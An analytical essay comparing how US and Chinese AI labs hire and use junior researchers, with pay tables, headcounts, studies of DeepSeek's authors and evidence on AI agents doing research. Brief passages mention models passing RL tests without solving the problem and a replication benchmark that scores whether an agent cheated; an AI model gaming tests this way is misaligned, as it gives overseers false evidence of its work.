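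OpenAI offers internships, although Lambert wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic "simply don't offer internships". OpenAI's *Emerging Talent* page lists them beside residencies and entry-level jobs. In January, the company advertised a software engineering internship for that autumn (*Software Engineer Internship / Co-op, Applied Emerging Talent (Fall 2026)*, 2026). It also sought doctoral students for the summer (*Software Engineer Systems Research Intern*). Both internships come under OpenAI's "Applied" early-career program, and the autumn one is in the department for applied AI. Lambert's broader contrast may therefore hold for the people who train the models, since the routes into OpenAI's research department are the Residency and the graduate cohort.

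Anthropic did not offer internships as of November 2026, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. It does run a Fellows program that resembles an internship in many ways. Fellows work full-time with a mentor for four months, and they don't need a doctorate or machine learning experience. The program initially focused on AI safety and later added subjects including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems, according to *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school.

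Anthropic's fellowship differs from a Chinese internship mainly in access. Fellows work mostly with open models and public interfaces, on projects meant to produce a paper or other published work. In one early cohort, more than 80% produced papers. In earlier rounds, Anthropic offered permanent jobs to between 25% and 50% of fellows. It sponsors visas for eligible permanent staff but not for fellows, so applicants need their own right to work in the US, the UK or Canada. OpenAI has a similar fellowship for outside safety researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026).

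Google takes students through internships and a separate student researcher program. Lambert says interns on Gemini fear being kept away from real work, but his account is secondhand and he gives no examples, so it is weak evidence.

Pay for beginners varies widely. The table converts each rate to a monthly figure, assuming 20 working days a month for ByteDance and a 40-hour week for the OpenAI internship. The figures exclude equity and bonuses and are not adjusted for San Francisco's higher cost of living. The Top Seed rate comes from press reports cited in Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Boosts Campus Hiring by 25%*, the Residency rate from OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025), and the Fellows program rate from Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

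| Scheme | Length | Published pay | Approximate monthly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance Top Seed internship | A year or more | 2,000 yuan a day | $5,600 |
| OpenAI systems research internship | Summer | $67 an hour | $11,600 |
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | $3,850 a week | $16,700 |
| OpenAI Residency | Six months | $18,300 a month | $18,300 |
| OpenAI graduate cohort | Permanent | $295,000 a year | $24,600 |

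A Top Seed intern earns about half as much as an OpenAI intern, but the pay is very high for China. Among common technology jobs advertised in China in early 2025, the best paid was designing algorithms for large language models, at about 68,000 yuan a month. A doctoral student on Top Seed earned 40,000 yuan a month, almost 60% of that.

US labs also hire people who need less training. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have a PhD, although the company says about half had no machine learning experience before they joined. Labs also recruit from one another, and White mentions pay packages for top US researchers worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Chinese researchers often change labs too, as Guo did, but few Chinese companies could match such offers.

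### Why US labs are more cautious

Anthropic does not explain on its careers page why it has no interns, so any explanation is an inference from how the labs behave.

Secrecy may explain why some labs keep students off their main models. Doctoral students need to publish, and a lab that keeps its methods private can't let them write up whatever they learn. Anthropic's Fellows program avoids this problem by having fellows work mostly on outside systems. The Allen Institute lets students work on its main models, but it publishes those models openly and has much less to protect. ByteDance doesn't fit this explanation. Lambert calls it the only closed frontier lab in China, yet it gives interns the same access as employees and encourages them to publish, though it may well check their papers first.

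Labs may also limit interns' access for security, since anyone with full access could take code or model weights, but if so, they apply this reasoning inconsistently. Youth and inexperience can't be the main concern, because OpenAI brings undergraduates into its research department. The concern might be that interns soon leave for a university or another employer, while permanent employees have equity and a career at stake. But OpenAI's residents are temporary too, and they work on active projects with its teams.

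Cost is a weaker explanation. At $67 an hour, an intern would earn about $139,000 over a full year, less than half the salary of a new graduate in the research cohort. Interns also use chips, but that should deter Chinese labs more than American ones. Xu writes that Chinese researchers were astonished when the visitors told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has for each researcher.

Beginners also take time to train. OpenAI gives its new graduates a month to learn its tools and look around, which would be a third of a three-month summer internship. ByteDance expects its interns to need up to six months to settle on a topic. A short internship inside a frontier lab could easily end before the student had contributed enough to justify the mentor's effort, while a placement of a year or two, or a permanent job, leaves plenty of time. Anthropic's fellows can finish a project in four months partly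 because they don't have to learn the company's internal systems first.

Training time therefore seems the most plausible of these reasons, with secrecy also contributing at some labs. If so, the Chinese labs' advantage comes from supervisors who let their students work there for a year or more. A US lab could try to make the same arrangement with American universities, but it would have to let the students publish.

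## Who works at the labs

Recruitment schemes show how beginners get into a lab, but not what share of the staff are beginners. Company filings, job adverts and the author lists on technical papers each give partial evidence of that share.

### Headcount and age

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to figures from its registration filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, according to the prospectus for its share listing, cited in Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Nearly 74% of them worked in research and development, and the average age was 29.

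Anthropic therefore employs about fourteen times as many people, but the gap in research staff is probably smaller. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 140 times the $117 million MiniMax reported in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), so it needs many more people for sales and customer support. Even so, MiniMax has only about 285 people in research. Anthropic would match that with one in twenty of its employees, so it almost certainly has many more researchers.

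The best evidence on who works at DeepSeek comes from the names on its papers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, group the 197 people credited on the V3 paper of December 2024 by role. 150 did research or engineering, 30 annotated data (writing or labelling training examples), and 17 worked in business or compliance. The research and engineering group had grown by 40% since the V2 paper seven months earlier.

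The table compares these figures with those for two OpenAI author lists, one of them for o1, the company's first reasoning model. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Group | Date | People | Share in research or engineering | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all staff | End of 2024 | About 940 | – | – |
| Anthropic, all staff | September 2026 | About 5,300 | – | – |
| OpenAI, authors on o1 | December 2024 | 265 | – | – |
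| OpenAI, contributors to GPT-5 | August 2025 | 483 | – | – |
| MiniMax, all staff | September 2025 | 385 | Nearly 74% | 29 |
| DeepSeek, authors on V3 | December 2024 | 197 | 76% | – |
| DeepSeek, authors on any of seven main papers | January 2024 to April 2026 | 356 | – | – |
| Typical Chinese model lab, Shao's estimate | 2026 | 100 to 200 | – | – |

Author lists are an imperfect measure of a lab's size because they can include people who have left and omit employees who did not work on the model. DeepSeek's 356 names accumulated over more than two years, so the lab may never have had that many people at once. The 197 names on V3's author list are probably a better guide to the lab's size at the time, and they are consistent with Shao's estimate.

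Few employees have been at these companies for long. At least four in five of Anthropic's employees joined after 2024, since the company had only about 940 people before then. MiniMax was founded in early 2022, so nobody had worked there for four years when it filed its prospectus. Experienced employees at both companies mostly gained their experience elsewhere. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, was born in 1989 and had been a vice president at SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company.

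The average age of 29 at MiniMax doesn't show that most of its staff are junior researchers. A 29-year-old could have seven years of experience after starting work at 22 with a bachelor's degree, or one year after finishing a doctorate at 28. The average also includes the quarter of employees who do no research.

Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, or at least $595,000 per employee for six months, much of it in shares. Z.ai, which trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, spent 3.18 billion yuan (roughly $450 million) on research and development in all of 2025, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Anthropic therefore spent about seven times as much on personnel in half a year as Z.ai spent on research and development in a full year. A lab with Z.ai's budget can't hire many people at Anthropic's pay levels,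 which gives it a good reason to look for talent among students.

### Experience in job adverts

Job adverts allow a more direct comparison of the two countries. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compares the technical jobs that ten companies were advertising on 23 June 2026. Six were Chinese (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba) and four were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind). The minimum experience required averaged 5.5 years at the US labs and 1.6 years at the Chinese ones. Among adverts that gave an explicit number, the US average was still 5.5 years, but the Chinese average was 3.4.

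The 1.6 figure is hard to assess because the researchers' footnotes give conflicting accounts of how they treated adverts that don't mention experience. According to one footnote, they counted these adverts as asking for zero years. According to the other, they left them out and assumed zero years only for campus adverts, which are for students and new graduates.

The difference matters because an advert with no stated experience requirement isn't necessarily open to beginners. If the Chinese adverts are treated as a single pool, about 53% of them must count as zero to bring the average down from 3.4 years to 1.6 (1 − 1.6/3.4). Campus adverts make up nearly 20% of the open engineering jobs. If the researchers counted adverts with no stated requirement as zero, those adverts make up the other 33% or so. Removing them while keeping the campus adverts at zero would give an average of 3.4 × 47/67,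 or about 2.4 years. If the researchers had already removed them, the right figure is 1.6. The US average is more than twice as high in either case.

The US average did not change, which suggests that the researchers left out adverts that gave no number. Counting those adverts as zero would have lowered the US average too, unless nearly every US advert gave a number.

Adverts don't show how many people a lab hires, though. OpenAI's posting for its graduate research cohort counts once however many graduates join, the same as an advert for a single senior engineer. A count on one day also overrepresents jobs that take longer to fill. If a lab hires ten graduates and ten senior engineers a year, and each graduate job stays open for one month and each senior job for six, then on an average day it will have five senior adverts up and fewer than one for graduates. The people hired may also have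 much more experience than the advertised minimum.

Official policy may also affect the number of campus adverts. Wu and colleagues point out that the Chinese government wants universities to treat campus recruitment as graduates' main route to work, and that the education ministry's campaigns aim to give each job-seeking graduate at least five listings. They suggest that such recruitment might break employment law in the United States. This can't fully explain the gap, since OpenAI also recruits new graduates for its research cohort. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, says the company hires for ability rather than experience, and the adverts suggest that its rivals have a similar preference.

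The Chinese jobs are also less concentrated in one city. Beijing appears in 63% of the Chinese adverts, and Hangzhou and Shanghai account for most of the rest. San Francisco has about 85% of the jobs at the US labs.

### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers up to January 2025 in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, and reconstructed their careers from the institutions recorded there. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which covers two more papers and 356 people. OpenAlex had institutions for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at institutions in China. In the first study, the figure was 111 of 201 (55.2%).

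That leaves 85 people with no known institution. The share with wholly Chinese careers is therefore between 41% (145 out of 356), if all 85 had worked or studied abroad, and 65% (230 out of 356), if none had. The true figure is more likely towards the top of that range. In the first study, ten authors had an OpenAlex profile but no institution. They averaged only 4.4 publications each, and Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior. People that new to research have had little time to work abroad.

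Mistaken identity probably also lowers the published figure. OpenAlex has to match papers to people, and many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters, so a false match can make a career spent in China look international. The US institutions it connects with DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Houston, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. The average author supposedly had 61 publications, which is implausible for a young team. Liang is listed among the researchers who moved between China and the United States several times, which would be odd for the head of a company in Hangzhou.

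The records look even less reliable for the 31 people who worked on every paper, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known institutions had never worked or studied outside China, compared with ten of 31 in 2026. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so these should be the same people, and few of them can have moved abroad while still working on DeepSeek's models. At least four people's records changed from wholly Chinese to international in a year, most likely because the catalogue changed. If the 2026 figures are right, the Key Team has more foreign experience than the other authors, which would make DeepSeek a weaker example of what a purely Chinese education can produce.

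The Key Team stayed at 31 people as the number of authors grew, so DeepSeek seems to have added newcomers around a stable core. DeepSeek credited 18 people as core contributors to R1 and 176 as contributors. All four core contributors to an earlier coding model were among the 18 and belonged to the Key Team. But appearing on every paper doesn't prove that someone is still at DeepSeek. Guo Daya, one of those four, moved to ByteDance in April 2026, the same month as the V4 paper.

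The DeepSeek staff who stayed have gained experience. A graduate who joined in time for the company's first paper, in January 2024, has about three years of experience by the end of 2026. DeepSeek could therefore have started with beginners and still have an experienced core now.

### Citations and seniority

Zegart and Johnston dispute the common view that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced researchers, using its authors' citation counts as evidence. In February 2025, the median was 249 citations for all authors and 501 for the Key Team. In the 2026 update, the medians were 681 and 1,200. The update gives the Key Team's earlier median as "roughly 700", which doesn't match the 501 in the original study.

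Citation counts for DeepSeek's researchers more than doubled in little over a year, which is too fast for growing seniority to explain. Most of the increase probably comes from the fame of DeepSeek's own papers, because a citation counts in full for every author of a paper. The R1 paper has 194 names on it. If 400 later papers cite it, a student who has never published anything else has 400 citations, more than the median of 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1. The Hoover Institution acknowledges that the rise partly reflects how quickly the field took up DeepSeek's work from 2025.

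The 2025 figures are better evidence because R1 was only a month old at the time, though DeepSeek's earlier papers had already had up to a year to collect citations. Zegart and Johnston also report each author's h-index, which a single famous paper can't inflate much. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each. The Key Team's median was 10. Even if all five DeepSeek papers counted towards that, a typical member would have had five others with ten or more citations. These researchers were therefore not complete unknowns, assuming that OpenAlex hadn't credited them with other people's work, but a productive student could build a similar record by the end of a doctorate.

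Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI doesn't settle the matter either. The two groups look similar by median, with an h-index of 7 for all DeepSeek authors and 6 for OpenAI's o1 authors, and citation counts of 249 and 338. OpenAI's average citation count was far higher, at about 4,400 against 1,060, because a few of its people are extremely well cited. Zegart and Johnston conclude that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better established than their counterparts at OpenAI. However, they compare DeepSeek's most regular authors with everyone on OpenAI's list, including people who may have had a small part in one project.

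Citation counts also leave out experience that produces no publications. An engineer who has run large computer systems at Google for fifteen years may have no citations, while a doctoral student with one popular paper can have hundreds. If US labs hire more people like the engineer, as the job adverts suggest, citation counts will understate their staff's experience. A better test would exclude each lab's own papers and count the years since a person's last degree or first full-time job.

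DeepSeek's staff in early 2025 were therefore probably young, with a core of capable researchers who had already published. This is consistent with Liang's policy of hiring for ability, since a strong publication record is one way for a student to show ability.

### Why DeepSeek's travellers mostly went home

The 2026 update found that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile contributors ended up in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of the 100 people in their study stayed at US institutions. The findings are compatible because the studies selected people in opposite ways.

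Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in the United States and checked who later left, while Zegart and Johnston traced the backgrounds of people who had worked on DeepSeek's models. Zegart and Johnston's study was therefore very unlikely to include anyone who went to the United States and stayed there at Google or a university.

A study of DeepSeek's authors can't show how many Chinese researchers the United States loses. If, for example, 100 of 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States return to China over six years, and 20 of those 100 join DeepSeek, the study will find 20 people with US experience, all of them in China. The return rate in the study will be 100%, but the rate among all 1,000 will be 10%.

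The 70% figure is low given that DeepSeek is a Chinese company. Some authors may have left for jobs or degrees abroad, and others may have been outside collaborators. Some of the records probably belong to other people with the same names. In the 2025 study, 15 of the 201 authors supposedly held US posts at the time, with employers that included Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka.

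The same problem affects the update's finding that the length of someone's stay in the United States didn't predict whether they returned. A long stay may well make people less likely to go home, because they have bought houses, started families or gained permanent residence. But the effect would be hard to see because the data leave out those who stayed for good. The data also include only 13 authors who had spent five years or more in the United States, too few to show much.

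The DeepSeek studies are more useful for judging what returnees bring with them. The 80 authors with some US affiliation averaged 4,108 citations, the most of any group in the update, although namesakes with long careers in American medicine or engineering could account for much of that. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with US ties had spent only one year in the US. A year is long enough to learn how a good research group works, but someone who visited for a year in 2018, for example, can't have learned how to train a 2025 model there.

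### Chinese-trained staff in US teams

In the 2025 study, 197 of the 201 DeepSeek authors with known institutions had studied or worked in China. US teams have more mixed backgrounds, but the two best-known figures for them measure different things.

The Economist found that 15% of GPT-5 contributors have a degree from a Chinese university. The share of Chinese-origin researchers can't be higher than that and may be lower, since some contributors could have gone to China for a master's degree. Among US-based NeurIPS authors, the share is 35%. The GPT-5 list includes non-technical staff, but they can't easily account for the whole difference. If The Economist traced all 483 contributors, about 72 have a Chinese degree. For those 72 to make up 35% of the technical staff, there could be only about 206 technical staff. More than half the list would then have to be non-technical, and none of those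 people could have a Chinese degree. OpenAI therefore probably employs a smaller share of Chinese-trained people than the US universities and other companies that publish at NeurIPS.

The other is the 50% figure for Meta's superintelligence lab, which 凤凰网 repeats in its account of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma. It comes from a leaked list of only the lab's original members, and the lab's makeup may be quite different a year later. "From China" could refer to citizenship, birthplace or education. Meta formed the group by recruiting established researchers, so the figure reflects who was in demand at the top of the market, not who fills ordinary jobs at a US lab.

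Casual observers use an even looser definition. When OpenAI launched its Images 2.0 model on a livestream in April 2026, people on Chinese social media remarked that at least half of the young Asian researchers around its chief executive, Sam Altman, were ethnically Chinese. Some of them may have grown up in California. A US visa restriction would affect any Chinese citizens in the group but not Americans of Chinese descent, so a count by ancestry would overstate how much the team depends on immigration from China.

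Chinese labs have begun to recruit abroad. When Wu and colleagues collected job adverts, MiniMax had 16 open jobs in San Francisco and others in cities including London and Seoul. Some of these were probably in sales, because the company earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China. An office in San Francisco would still let it hire people who have worked at the US labs and don't want to move to Shanghai.

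## What junior researchers contribute, and what AI agents now do

A lab's headcount and average age don't show which parts of the work its junior researchers do. Making a model involves at least six kinds of task: choosing research directions, designing experiments, building data and RL environments, writing and debugging training code, interpreting results, and deciding what goes into the final model. Junior researchers clearly do some of these well, while others seem to require experience, though most of the evidence for that is practitioners' testimony.

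### Who can do which task

Building data and RL environments is probably the easiest work for junior researchers to start with. Anyone who programs well can write a problem for the model and a test that checks the answer. Nathan Lambert reports in Interconnects that researchers at Chinese labs spend a lot of time building environments themselves because they find those sold in China rather poor. US labs buy more of theirs, and Lambert had heard of prices above $10 million for a single environment. The work is dull but valuable, as DeepSeek's post-training gains showed. Experience probably helps people notice a test that a model could pass without solving the problem.

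Good programmers can also contribute to training code quite early in their careers, as OpenAI's hiring of contest winners straight from university suggests. Contributing to large training runs is harder, because some faults appear only when thousands of chips have worked together for weeks. Few people have seen such a fault, and fewer have fixed one.

A supervised beginner can design an ablation, and some students do much more. The 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, an RL method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. The paper's first three authors did the work as interns at DeepSeek. In the United States, Stanford doctoral students led the work on FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the step in which a model relates each token to the others. Labs around the world now use both methods. However, famous successes don't show how often students produce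 comparable work, and an author list doesn't show who suggested the problem.

Choosing a research direction seems to take longer to learn. ByteDance gives its Top Seed interns up to six months to settle on a topic with a mentor's help, so the company doesn't expect even very strong doctoral students to choose well alone. Researchers call the ability to choose well "taste". Lambert found that the other Chinese labs admire DeepSeek's taste more than anyone else's, but that reputation doesn't measure how well DeepSeek chooses.

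Interpreting results also takes judgement. When one small model scores half a point higher than another, it is hard to tell whether the gain is due to chance and whether it will hold in a model a hundred times larger. People who have seen promising results disappear at scale should be better at this, but nobody seems to have tested whether they are.

Lambert writes that improvements have to fit together, so some brilliant people's work gets left out of the final model. He had heard that US labs sometimes need to pay off a top researcher to stop complaints, though he wasn't sure the story was true. Whoever decides what to leave out needs authority as well as skill. DeepSeek's Key Team, the 31 people who worked on all its main papers, could supply both, but the papers don't record who decided what.

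### The case for juniors and the case for seniors

In his Interconnected account, Kevin Xu calls the interns the "workhorses" of China's leading labs and puts their average age in the mid-20s. They work very long hours. Some researchers came in during a national holiday, and Xu thinks they probably slept on cots in the office hallway.

The speed at which methods have changed gives some support to the labs' view that seniority counts for little. Lambert points out that in a few years the main way to improve a model went from making it bigger to scaling up RL, and then to training agents. One Chinese scientist told him that being new was a strength. Lambert also found people at the Chinese labs more willing to do unglamorous work and less concerned with getting their own ideas into the model.

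However, he attributes much of this to Chinese culture. The researchers he met were both young and Chinese, so he couldn't separate the effects of culture and age without also seeing older Chinese teams and younger American ones.

The main argument for senior researchers is that a leader who picks a bad direction can waste months of everyone's work, while a student who picks a bad ablation wastes a few days of computing. Opening new directions may also take different habits from following proven ones. Lambert mentions the stereotype that Chinese researchers produce less field-founding work, and some technical leaders in China doubted this would change soon, because it would require redesigning education and incentives. The anonymous lab employee who replied to his essay agreed that China's engineering culture helps with execution and fast iteration, but doubted it would be enough to build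 superintelligence, which also takes maturity and thinking from many disciplines. These remarks concern a whole research system, so they are also weak evidence about seniority.

No study has varied researchers' seniority while holding compute fixed. A proper test would give the same chips, data and problem to several teams of new graduates and several teams of veterans. Comparing real labs can't separate the effect of seniority from that of compute, because the US labs that ask for more experience in their job adverts also have far more compute.

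### When extra people help

An invented example makes the relation between staff and compute easier to see. Suppose that a lab's output follows this rule:

experiments per month = min(compute budget ÷ cost of a run, researchers × runs each can manage)

A lab can run only as many experiments as its chips can handle and its people can set up and check. Suppose the lab has 1,000,000 GPU-hours a month for research, where a GPU-hour is one GPU, the type of chip labs use for training, working for an hour. If each run uses 5,000 GPU-hours, the lab has enough for 200 runs a month. If each researcher can manage two runs a month, 100 researchers will use all the GPU-hours.

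| Invented case | Researchers | Runs the chips allow | Runs the staff can manage | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people | 50 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Too many people | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Three times the compute | 100 | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Runs at half the cost | 100 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

With 50 researchers, half of the lab's chips sit idle, and each junior who joins adds two experiments until the lab reaches 100 researchers. After that, additional researchers add none. If the lab triples its compute, it can use up to 300 people, and if it instead halves the compute each run needs, it can use up to 200.

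Chinese labs probably have more people than their compute can support, judging by their researchers' astonishment at OpenAI's resources. Xu reports that the labs already reserve much of their compute for experiments. Some split their chips 3:1:1 between research, pre-training and post-training, while others put about half of their compute into research.

That makes their enthusiasm for students slightly puzzling. If chips are the limit, extra labour adds nothing, and a lab would do better to choose its experiments more carefully. Suppose 5% of the 200 monthly experiments lead to an improvement worth keeping, which gives ten improvements a month. A team with better judgement might raise the share to 8% and get 16 from the same chips. On this reasoning, a lab that is short of compute should want experienced people more than a lab with plenty of compute does.

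Junior researchers may suit a fast follower partly because their lower salaries leave the lab more money for chips. But the lab's position as a follower probably matters more. Knowing which methods have already worked elsewhere raises its share of successful experiments, even if its own judgement is no better. Juniors could therefore be good enough for replication but a poor choice for a lab that had to find the next direction alone.

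The rule is too strict in one respect, because spare people can still do useful work, such as looking for ways to make each run use less compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a smoother formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. "Labour" here means useful research work, whether people or AI systems do it, and the exponents are modelling choices. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by about 1.46 (2^0.55), doubling research compute alone by about 1.37, and doubling both by 2.

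### Agents as junior researchers

AI agents now do much of what a junior researcher does. How much they can do unsupervised depends on whether someone else has chosen the problem and can check the answer.

The clearest evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. Because the papers weren't public, the agent couldn't look up the answers. It had six days and $3,000 in model credit, plus separate credit for GPUs. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

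The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed much the same directions as the human authors, but dismissed them after testing them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never really changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments. They also left more than half of their model credit unspent.

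Most of these failures were in choosing directions, designing experiments and interpreting results, the tasks that also seem hardest for human beginners. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failures when it was tested on one of the questions. But the study covered only two questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test.

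Other AI systems have had papers accepted, including Zochi, which got one into the main proceedings of a leading language-research conference in 2025 with human help preparing the manuscript. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

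Replication should suit agents better, because a published paper supplies the question and the method. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) tests this with 310 tasks, each made by removing one results figure from one of 100 well-known papers dated 1990 to 2026. An agent reads the paper without the figure, writes the code, runs the experiment and recreates the figure. It has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an Nvidia H200 GPU. If the original experiment was too big for that, the agent must design a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

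A second AI system then inspects the code and the result. It scores five things between 0 and 1: whether the figure looks right, whether the figure supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, whether the agent used its computing time well, and whether the agent cheated. The agent's score is the average of the five.

Falck and colleagues also trained their own agent, Faraday, on 242 of the tasks, applying a modified version of GRPO to a fairly small open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba. Faraday instructs OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running the much larger GPT-5.5, and checks its work. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 73% of the training tasks. The other 68 tasks, which came from papers applying AI to the sciences, are a fairer test because Faraday wasn't trained on them. It beat both agents on 60% of those, with an average score 6% higher than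 Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's.

Faraday's advantage came mostly from more thorough experiments. In one task, an agent playing a computer game was supposed to learn skills and then use them on new problems. Claude's best attempt gave the agent a ready-made library of skills, so it never tested whether learned skills carry over. Faraday ran the learning phase first. In another task, Codex tried to build a small network by hand when training failed. Faraday stopped it, much as a good supervisor would correct a student, and found a way to train the network properly.

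Where Faraday was far ahead in the automated scores, experts mostly agreed, ranking it above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons. They agreed much less on harder tasks, where two versions of the automated judge disagreed. Two experts' rankings of replications on these tasks had a correlation of 0.30, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. These experts were doctoral students or had PhDs, and many had published at top conferences, so judging research is evidently difficult for people too.

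Every agent scored lower on newer papers, and papers about language models were among the hardest. Falck and colleagues suggest two reasons: a model's training data contains less about recent work, and recent experiments use more compute, so they are harder to shrink sensibly. A lab trying to follow the frontier mostly wants to reproduce recent papers about language models, which are among those the agents handle worst.

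The tasks also use only one-seventh of a GPU for an hour, or about 0.14 GPU-hours, while the invented lab's runs use 5,000 GPU-hours, about 35,000 times as much. Faraday still beat Claude on five of eight larger tasks, but those allowed at most eight GPUs for eight hours, or 64 GPU-hours, and each agent had only one attempt.

Papers leave out many details that a replicator needs. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang et al., March 2026) divides the missing knowledge into three kinds, borrowing from the sociologist Harry Collins. Relational knowledge is what authors leave out because they assume readers know earlier work. Somatic knowledge is a practitioner's feel for what will work. Collective knowledge is the set of habits a research community shares, such as its usual way of preparing data.

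The PaperRepro system has a method for recovering each kind of tacit knowledge. It copies and adapts code from related papers, repeatedly runs its own program and fixes what goes wrong, and collects lessons that recur across many similar papers. Some of what it recovers isn't strictly tacit, because another paper's public code already contains it. In recommendation and time-series tasks, over 70% of the first-draft code came from related papers.

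Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graphs. They measured the difference between its results and those of the official code, as a percentage of the larger number. If the official code scores 0.80 and PaperRepro's code scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for the best existing system. Removing the step of running and fixing the code increased the gap most, from about 10% to about 50%. Code that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%, so some of that increase reflects ordinary bugs rather than a lack of practical know-how.

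The result suggests that trial and error can replace a good deal of experience when each trial takes little compute. PaperRepro also had the published result as a target, as a fast follower often does. But none of the 40 papers was about training a large language model, where one trial can occupy hundreds of chips. A lab training one can't try everything until something works, so it still needs people who can make good guesses about what to try.

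### How much of the labs' research AI does

Agents may do better inside the companies that make them, with internal tools and guidance from staff. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. They add that the 81-page report on the model doesn't mention this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much more thorough. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

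Both numbers are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

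Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. But a lab also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to buy more research compute for them. Allowing for that brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Under the formula he uses, labour alone would have to rise about 3.5 times to double the rate of progress. His argument depends on Anthropic's incentives, so the company's actual figures for research compute would be a better test.

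Google, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. Yet in late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

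Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work without raising the overall pace if people then wait for experiments to finish or if each new improvement is harder to find than the last. A lab also has more reason to promote its progress in an executive's statement than in a safety report. Either way, we can't generalize from Anthropic's speed-up to all US labs.

### Do agents make students less valuable?

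Cheap agents could reduce the invented lab's demand for juniors. Suppose that agents take over most of the coding and monitoring, so each researcher can manage six runs a month instead of two. The lab's chips still allow only 200 runs a month, which 34 people can now manage instead of 100. The other 66 add no experiments unless the lab buys more chips.

A lab with ten times the compute could run 2,000 experiments a month. It would need 1,000 researchers to do so without agents, but only 334 with them. If it had just 300 researchers, agents would raise its monthly output from 600 experiments to 1,800. Agents therefore help most at labs that have plenty of chips but few researchers, which describes the leading US labs better than the Chinese ones. If agents keep improving, China's large supply of capable graduates should become a smaller advantage.

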